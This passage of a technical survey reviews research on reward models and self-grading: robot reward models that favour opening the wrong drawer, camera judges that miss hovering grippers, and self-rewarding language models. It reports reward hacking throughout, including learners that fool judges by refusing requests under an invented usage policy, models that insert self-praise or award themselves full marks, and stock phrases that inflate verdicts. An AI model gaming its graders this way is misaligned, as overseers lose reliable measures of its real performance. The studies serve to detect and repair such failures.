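
1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation scenes.
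2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

In their studies, this took 120 to 512 attempts. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can watch the recordings. When the researchers scored the videos of the real arm before reinforcement learning, wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too.

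Working out which attempts a failure replaces requires some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the right comparison was with the overall mean. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the right comparison was with successes.

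Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube that was. From this, the researchers predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often when a nearly red decoy was in the second position, and that swapping the two cubes would prevent the increase. Both predictions were correct.

| Setting | Wrong-object score | Score it competes with | Wrong-object failures before | After |
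|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% | 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% | 26% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% | 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% | 0% |

In a third arrangement, the decoy stayed in the second position but was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer scored blue stacks low, and the policy chose the same position for both colours, so the researchers predicted no increase in wrong-object stacks. They again fell to zero. With the same reward model and task, the policy thus learned either the right behaviour or the wrong one, depending on the cubes' positions and colours.

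The check predicted correctly in all nine of the researchers' full training studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. Several of the studies share a task and a starting policy, so the nine tests are not all independent. The check also covers only failures that the designer has named. A designer who had not listed "opens the wrong drawer" as an outcome would have counted it with the other failures and received no warning.

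### Repairing the reward

Training less does not solve the problem. In the Robometer runs from a second starting policy, wrong-object failures were already rising at the first checkpoint and rose further at each later one. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" also fails, because the difference ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

Luo and colleagues found a fix that requires a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the video frames again and gave the new frames to Robometer. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed it beside an unchanged cabinet. The mean score of wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

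Training with the repaired reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same changes as training with the true drawer position. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials rather than 24.2%.

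Two controls show which part of the repair matters. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem on either task. With a cruder rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, training failed and successes fell to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld the reward for nearly every success.

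If the robot trains in the real world, nobody can put the objects back afterwards and film the attempt again. An alternative is to train a small classifier on labelled attempts, which the researchers did for one task, the drawer, using 384 labels from the simulator. From the second starting policy, training on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. Training on Robometer, a large general reward model, raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's worked no better than using the classifier alone.

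### When a better robot leaves harder failures

A detector can also become less reliable without influencing training. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, showed this with a simulated arm that had to release a cube inside a tray. In each round, the arm made 100 attempts, and the researchers refitted its controller's settings to the successful ones. The simulator determined which attempts had succeeded. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, also judged each attempt from a final image taken by a low camera in front of the tray, but the researchers recorded its verdicts only for comparison.

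The failure of interest was a hover, in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| | No training | Training on true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that were hovers and that the judge accepted | 5.0% | 0.9% |

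The judge never changed, but the share of remaining hovers that were below the tray's rim rose from 31% to 53%. At that height, the rim can hide the gap under the cube from the low camera. In a separate test with staged hovers, the judge accepted 148 of 160 below the rim and none of 160 above it. Guan and colleagues call this change in the failures coverage shift, because training moves them into a region that the original test of the judge may not have covered.

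The true labels gave the robot no reward for fooling the judge, so this is not exploitation. Accepted hovers also fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%, so the robot did not become more dangerous overall. However, an operator who relied on the judge to catch the remaining hovers would miss half of them rather than a third.

Some of the effect comes from the design of the experiment. Refitting the controller to all attempts, good and bad, raised the share of hovers the judge accepted to 41.4% without improving success. The fitting procedure also capped the probability of releasing the cube at 98%, so a few hovers would always remain. The same height settings governed both released and unreleased cubes, so learning to release cubes lower also lowered the hovers. A neural network policy might not link the two heights, and the result covers only one judge, one task and one camera position.

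In a companion experiment, Guan and colleagues used the judge to select the training data. They tested every combination of two judges, two tasks and two camera positions, and the robot improved in all eight settings. Starting policies succeeded in roughly 57% to 69% of attempts and final policies in 76% to 96%, compared with 97% when the researchers selected the data using true labels. In most settings, an imperfect judge was therefore enough to achieve most of the available improvement.

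The weakest result came from the smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, with the low front camera. It accepted many cubes that lay on the table behind the tray. In a later experiment with five runs per setting, the researchers shuffled this judge's verdicts among the true failures in each batch, and separately among the true successes. This kept the number of errors the same, but the errors were no longer concentrated in particular kinds of failure. Final success was 92.8% with the shuffled errors and 75.8% with the judge's original errors. Cubes ended up behind the tray in 1.2% of attempts with the shuffled errors and 15.4% with the original ones. The difference in targeted failures was clearly above zero in four of the eight settings and uncertain in the others.

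A second camera view helped where the first one hid the failure. For the smaller judge on the tray task, checking again from another angle before accepting an attempt raised the final success rate from 75.6% to 94.0%. A stricter cut-off was less reliable. In one stacking setting, it discarded so many real successes that the final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

### Checks that fall behind the robot

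Better cameras would not prevent every shift of this kind. In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write programs that identify recurring types of failure in failed attempts, such as hovering over a bell without pressing it. Another program then demonstrates how to avoid the failure or recover from it, and the robot trains on the demonstrations. The benchmark decides whether an attempt succeeded. The programs that identify failures read object positions directly from the simulator, so a hidden gap or a poor camera angle cannot affect them.

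After one round of training, the robot succeeded more often on all three benchmarks, and the old programs correctly identified far fewer of its failures.

| Benchmark | Original policy's failures | Next policy's failures, same programs | Next policy's failures, revised programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 94% | 72% | 94% |

One household task, canning meat, illustrates why. The robot had to take a jar out of a cabinet, open the lid and put a sausage inside. At first, 51% of attempts ended with the jar still in the cabinet. After a round of training, only 12% did, but the share that got the jar out and never opened the lid rose from 24% to 40%. A program written for the first problem is of little use for the second. The last column of the table may somewhat overstate how well the revised programs work, because Qi and colleagues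 measured them on the same attempts that guided the revision.

The opposite problem, a check that keeps passing failed attempts, appears in *ReSkill* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026). A coding agent wrote and revised programs for a two-armed robot, and each stage of a program checked its own result. In one task, the robot had to store four tools in matching slots. Late in development, 176 of 202 simulated attempts succeeded, and 24 of the 26 failures had passed every stage check. If all the successes passed too, the checks alone would have given a success rate of 99%, when the true rate was 87%.

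A high share of undetected failures is expected in a system like this, because the robot tries again when a check fails. It has a chance to correct the mistakes its checks detect, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones the checks miss. Sun and colleagues found these mistakes because the benchmark scored the whole task separately. The recordings showed tools that were in their slots but not lying flat. The agent added a check that measured tilt, and a movement that pressed down the raised side. Over three revisions, which also changed how the robot gripped and carried the tools, successes on a fixed set of 40 scenes rose from 33 to 38.

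The separate score also led the system to reject two bad revisions and go back to the earlier program. In both, the agent had changed how the robot lowered the pliers, which seemed to address a visible fault, but successes fell from 33 out of 40 to 26 with one revision and 27 with the other.

### Comparing perceived with true success

The simplest test after training is to compare the detector's ratings of the final policy's attempts with an independent measure of the same attempts. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *SOLE-R1* on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. The robot started with random movements, and its only reward was a vision-language model's estimate of its progress. For each task, the researchers compared perceived success, based on the model's highest progress estimate, with true success, based on the highest reward under the task's real criterion.

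Low true success can then have two explanations. If perceived success is high, the robot has learned to exploit the grader. If perceived success is also low, the grader scored the failures correctly but gave the robot too little guidance to learn from. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, supplied the reward, the robot exploited the grader in most failed tasks. When the researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, supplied it, most failures came from too little guidance.

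SOLE-R1 is also evidence that a learned grader can work as the only reward. With it, the robot reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts from across all the methods and sorted the failures by hand. In 42% of GPT-5's cases and 9% of SOLE-R1's, the main error was reporting a success that the images contradicted.

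Comparing perceived and true success is less informative when real and false progress rise together. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score rose by 0.14 and the true success rate by 0.10, so perceived and true success would have appeared to improve by similar amounts. Only a count of the failures by type showed the wrong-drawer errors.

If the comparison does reveal exploitation, the detector may need more training on failed attempts. SOLE-R1's training data included simulated attempts in which the researchers had inserted random actions into expert demonstrations, sending the robot off course. They also trained a version without these attempts, using only expert recordings and copies with some segments played backwards. When that version provided the reward, exploitation was substantially more common. Robots learned to hover near the target or line up with it, and the model scored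 this as progress.

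## Letting a language model judge its own answers

When an attempt is a piece of text, the language model that wrote it can also grade it. This extends self-graded training to tasks such as giving advice or writing summaries, for which nobody has a sensor or a test program. But the answer and the verdict come from the same model, so if it has learned a false date, for example, it may put the date in an answer and then mark the answer correct.

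### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the procedure that later work builds on. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions. They also trained it on 1,630 example judgments, keeping only those whose scores agreed with human rankings of the answers. A round of self-graded training then had five steps:

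1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the human examples. In the main experiments, a separate model that never changed did this.
2. The learner writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The learner scores each answer out of 5, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the harness averages the scores.
4. The harness pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the pair if their scores are equal.
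5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The updated model starts the next round as both learner and grader.

The researchers ran two of these rounds.

| | Before self-grading | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
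| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School maths problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

GPT-4 decided which answers won. The researchers compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and their votes also favoured the later models.

The model became a slightly better judge as it became a better writer, although the new training pairs included no examples of judging. Most of its skill as a judge still came from the human-ranked examples, which had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Self-grading added three points. Yuan and colleagues warned that longer answers may account for some of the gain in win rate, because judges tend to score them higher. Self-grading also did little for mathematics and logical reasoning, and they inferred that it mainly helps a model use knowledge it already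 has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addressed the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge a solution step by step.

This procedure uses scores only to rank answers to the same prompt. If the judge added half a point to every answer's score, the pairs would stay the same. Training goes wrong when the judge ranks a worse answer above a better one, for instance because it is longer or sounds more certain.

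### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step that trains the judge directly. The model writes 11 judgments of each answer, and the harness picks the answer whose scores vary most. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", then compares those judgments in pairs and chooses the more accurate one in each pair. DPO trains the model on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the harness also chooses the shortest answer among those with nearly equal top scores.

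Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%. The older procedure reached 35.5% with the same rule on length, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on training the judge.

The judge also began to give higher scores. Its mean score for the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge increasingly favoured the higher one, choosing it 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. An equal increase for every answer would not have mattered, but scores crowded near the maximum no longer separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they identify this crowding as a limit on further progress. The judge's agreement with human rankings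 improved early on and then declined.

### Benchmarks that use a language model as judge

The win rates in both papers come from GPT-4, so they show that a second language model preferred the new answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can win that preference with answers that are useless to the person asking. The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning. The researchers then trained learners to score well with each small judge.

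Learners trained with the immediate judges soon scored higher with those judges and lower with the reference judge. Learners trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with both those judges and the reference judge by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and adding a note that the refusal was appropriate. This worked even though the reference judge's instructions already contained a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

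The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. One of these learners, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 picks the winners. The two kinds of small judge had looked similar on a fixed set of answers, so testing them that way did not predict the results of training with them. For the self-rewarding results, the blind comparison by people is therefore better evidence than the win rates, even though it covered only 50 instructions and the researchers did the judging.

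### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated self-rewarding rounds settle into a stable result. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its own answer, not a written judgment. An answer therefore scores highly if the model was already likely to produce it.

The theorem concerns the model's top answer to a prompt, the one it gives the highest probability. After T rounds with n training examples each, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

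(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)],

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, so it is large for an uncertain model. The constant c is the lowest probability that any top answer has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up.

The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a hesitant starting model matters less with each round. Fu and colleagues argue for repeating the process because they also proved that a single round can't be reliable when κ₀ is as large as the number of examples. The result assumes that the model can represent the ideal outcome of each update, and that c and γ stay above zero throughout. Since c and γ describe the whole run, nobody can measure them beforehand.

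The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 answers 398 in 60% of attempts, 408 (the correct answer) in 30%, and 418 in 10%. As the previous section showed, training with a KL penalty multiplies each frequency by exp(score/β). Here the score is the logarithm of the answer's frequency, so with β = 1 each round squares the frequencies and rescales them to sum to 1.

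| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| 408 (correct) | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 418 | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The model becomes almost certain of a wrong answer, which counts as success under the theorem. If the model had initially favoured 408, the same process would have raised accuracy from 60% to 94%. The theorem therefore guarantees the model's confidence in its first choice, not the true quality of that choice. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

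### More convincing wrong answers

Maths problems with known answers can be used to check a self-judging loop against the truth. In Zhou's experiment from the first section, Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and its pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Each round used 128 training questions with four answers each. The harness paired an answer the judge had accepted with one it had rejected, and the model was trained on these pairs using DPO. The test covered 1,319 other problems, and three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result. In longer, five-round runs, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat.

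The new wrong answers were tidily laid out and shorter on average than the old ones, but their arithmetic was wrong. Rewarding the judge's verdict raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. In the control runs, which rewarded exact matches with the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point.

As the first section showed, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the learner's accuracy. It reaches this ceiling when the judge accepts everything. Zhou compared the gap after training with the ceiling calculated from accuracy before training.

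| Learner and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths without written reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths without written reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with written reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | Not reported |

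The gap was small with written reasoning, but the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the judge is reliable, and the judge could do much worse on harder problems.

Inflation also doesn't occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both learner and judge, using five seeds. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no clear change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A single run without inflation could therefore easily be luck.

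### Why a panel of judges shares errors

An obvious defence is to have a different model judge the answers. Zhou gave the 4B learner's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training, including models from other developers. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the learner's own judge | 65% | 91% |
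| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The learner had trained only on its own judge's verdicts, yet all five judges came to accept its wrong answers more often. The panel in the last row accepted an answer only if all three members did, and it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. That was the lowest rate among three runs, which averaged 65%. The panel also became almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, as its Youden's index fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

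If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards, in each case the product of the judges' individual rates. The judges therefore shared many errors from the beginning. After training, the larger problem was that each judge accepted too many wrong answers on its own.

Zhou explains the shared errors by what a judge without an answer key can observe. It can assess how plausible an answer looks, and what looks plausible to one language model tends to look plausible to another. Let s stand for how plausible a wrong answer looks, and qᵢ(s) for the chance that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with s and the judges share nothing else, then

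average of [q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃.

Suppose half of a learner's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then has a false positive rate of 50%. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. But all three accept 73% of the convincing wrong answers and almost none of the others, so a panel that requires all three to accept has a false positive rate of 36.5%. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers convincing, the panel's rate rises to 66% with the same judges.

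Outside training, several groups have measured how much shared errors weaken a panel. When n judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single judge. The panel is therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. At the overall average of 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth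 only 1/0.36, or 2.8.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the errors they shared. A panel can still be useful for labelling a fixed set of items. The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members.

A panel of judges becomes less reliable when a model is trained against it. When Zhou rewarded the learner only for answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the learner's accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge outside the panel, also accepted more of the wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%.

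### Solving the problem before judging

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem independently and reject the learner's answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained learner's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the learner's, and counted the learner's answer as correct only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the learner's answer the whole time.

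The 1.2% rate represents a single mistake, since about 90 of the 128 answers in the sample were wrong. In a stricter version on all 1,319 test problems, the judge never saw the learner's answer. It accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate and accepted 97% of the right ones. The remedy also worked with a Llama judge, which accepted 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to commit first.

This method has a ceiling of its own. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, which can't happen more often than it makes mistakes at all. If b is the judge's accuracy on the problems the learner got wrong, then

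FPR ≤ 1 − b.

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so its ceiling was 7%. The rate of 71.9% is about ten times as high, so the judge that was only told to solve the problem must have been influenced by the answer it was shown.

When Zhou used the version with the hidden answer as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, which puts the true rate of accepting wrong answers below about 1%. However, the learner's accuracy barely changed.

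It also depends on a judge that can solve the task. In these experiments, the judge was far better at the problems than the learner, which had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Zhou tested weaker judges on programming problems, without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge chose among them, and hidden tests showed which ones worked. The table gives the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate of the chosen programs.

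| Judge | Judges the program directly | Commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |

Having each judge commit to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge but left a large gap. A 14B judge did no better, with a gap of 22.5 points.

The comparison also needs an answer that two solvers would write in the same way. Two good summaries of one article may share hardly a sentence, so a mismatch would not show that either is bad. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work. Even for maths problems, the low false positive rate depends on the judge and the learner making different mistakes. If both misread a question in the same way, their wrong answers will match, producing a false positive.

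### Grades that set the reward directly

Self-rewarding training uses scores to rank answers. It is riskier to make the grade itself the reward and also train the model on how it grades. Africa and Ting (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* An agent is wireheading when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task.

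The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Africa and Ting trained them under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Under Selfgrade, the reward does not depend on the quality of the answer, so the best strategy is to award full marks every time. If grades run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns at most r on average, always writing 1 earns at least 1 − r more per attempt on average.

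Llama's results on the summaries were consistent with this. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with a true score of 0.20 under Control. The true score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, so even a good summary would score well below 1.

The Honest condition separates the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, Llama's grades exceeded its true scores by 0.92 under Selfgrade and by 0.55 under Honest. More than half of the inflation therefore occurred even when the grade did not affect the reward, and linking the two added the rest. On reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, the grades under Honest were about right or too low. The Honest condition is less useful as a remedy, because it needs the outside score that self-grading is supposed to replace.

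Inflated grades did not always stop a model from doing the task. Under Selfgrade, Mistral overstated its results but still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. The experiment covered only two fairly small models and 500 training rounds on 100 examples per task, so it provides little evidence about how a larger model would behave.

### Late collapse and a few true answers

A self-judging loop can also work very well for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and let it write out its reasoning. After each solution, they asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?", and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Across six runs, it stayed close to that of an otherwise identical model trained on the true answers.

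The researchers then continued training far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply. The learner filled its solutions with stock claims that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer over and over. High accuracy had not protected the learner for long. At 90% accuracy, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can be at most 10 points, but that maximum grows as accuracy falls.

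Rentschler and Roberts tried averaging the verdicts of four models: the learner itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the learner learned phrasing that most of the judges approved. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires problems with known correct answers.

Showing the judge the true answers to 10% of the training questions kept accuracy stable. With 1%, or about one question in each batch of 96, accuracy declined only slightly. The model judged its answers to the remaining questions unaided. The steady supply of correct labels that Arazo and colleagues used in image classification had a similar effect.

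The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. If a stock phrase raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary question, the reward increases by about 0.1. If the judge detects a wrong answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9. The penalty on a rare question with a known answer can therefore outweigh many small gains from stock phrases. This explanation is untested, and the result comes from one small model on school maths, where the correct answer is a single number.

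Developers of larger models use a similar mixture. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions, with a language model scoring the predictions. The trained model began to insert praise for itself, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat terms from the judge's instructions. The team combined the judge's scores with rule-based correctness checks in a ratio of 9 to 1. It also instructed the judge to require exact matches wherever the correct output was predictable, and hid the trained model's reasoning from the judge. The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable, but the team introduced these measures together, so their separate effects are unknown.

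## Using agreement or confidence as the reward

A simpler alternative to the judges in the previous section is to count how often the learner reaches the same result, or to measure the probability the learner assigned to its own words. Both methods assume that a model is more often right when it is consistent or confident. That is frequently true at the start of training, but training can make it false.

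### Rewarding the most common answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a simple form of majority-vote reward on maths problems. Each training step goes like this:

1. The learner writes n solutions to each question in a small batch. The researchers used 32 solutions to each of 16 questions.
2. The harness extracts the final answer from each solution and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label. Solutions with no readable answer don't vote.
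3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The update makes solutions that scored above their question's average more probable, and those that scored below it less probable.

If 20 of 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625, so each of the 20 scores 0.375 above average and each of the other 12 scores 0.625 below. If all 32 agree, every solution scores the average, so the question has no effect on the update, even if the answer is wrong. Training with an answer key samples about as many solutions, so voting requires no extra sampling.

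### Rewarding confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Confidence rewards use those probabilities directly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four such rewards with majority voting. For a text of T tokens, where pₜ is the probability of the token the model wrote at position t, the rewards are as follows.

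| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) × sum of ln pₜ |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) × sum of Hₜ |
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token probabilities |

Entropy, H, measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Self-certainty is high when the model's probabilities are far from equal. Unlike a vote, these rewards don't need a final answer that a program can extract and compare.

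### Two rounds on one question

He et al. used the exp(reward/β) rule for training with a KL penalty to calculate how majority voting changes a model's answers to a single question. The most common answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so each round multiplies the most common answer's weight by e^(1/β) before rescaling.

Suppose the most common answer starts with 40% of the samples and the second most common with 30%, and β = 1, so the multiplier is e, or about 2.72. After one round, the second answer's share falls to 0.30 / (0.40 × 2.72 + 0.60) = 18%.

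| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 40% | 64% | 83% |
| Second | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| All others | 30% | 18% | 8% |

Two rounds of rewarding agreement raise accuracy from 40% to 83% when the most common answer is right, but lower it from 30% to 8% when the most common answer is wrong and the second most common is right. The vote doesn't indicate which case applies.

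Each round multiplies the winner's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), so its share p approaches 100% as long as it keeps winning. Real training takes only a small step towards this ideal each round.

### Why voting works at first

Voting helps, sometimes a lot, when the most common answer is usually right. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models by majority vote on the questions from four maths and science benchmarks, without the answers. Average accuracy rose from 31.7% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.3% to 37.8% for Qwen2.5-Instruct-3B.

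The example above treats each question as if the model trained on it alone, but in practice one update combines many questions and changes weights that they all share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that in batches of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. The update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

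Wilson and colleagues also compared the update from votes with the update from true answers on five models. After correction for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction. Errors from wrong votes varied from question to question and mostly cancelled out, while the useful part of the signal added up. Randomly reversing 30% of the true rewards also preserved the direction, as a Youden's index of 0.4 would suggest. The direction was lost when the researchers reversed the same share using a single rule that selected the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones.

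He and colleagues saw both effects. When they trained a small model on one question at a time with a confidence reward, the training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred for 22 of 25 questions. But training on six questions where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong corrected the model's answers to two questions it had not trained on.

Errors cancel only if those on different questions have little in common. The cancellation also applies to single updates, and small differences can accumulate over a run. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, training on true answers still gave better final results.

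### Collapse to a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. When the model trained on two of the sets, MATH and past AIME competition papers, voting matched the best results of training on true answers, within statistical uncertainty. At its peak, training with voting roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

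On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy first rose about as fast as it did with training on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model was now producing nearly random text followed by the same template answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

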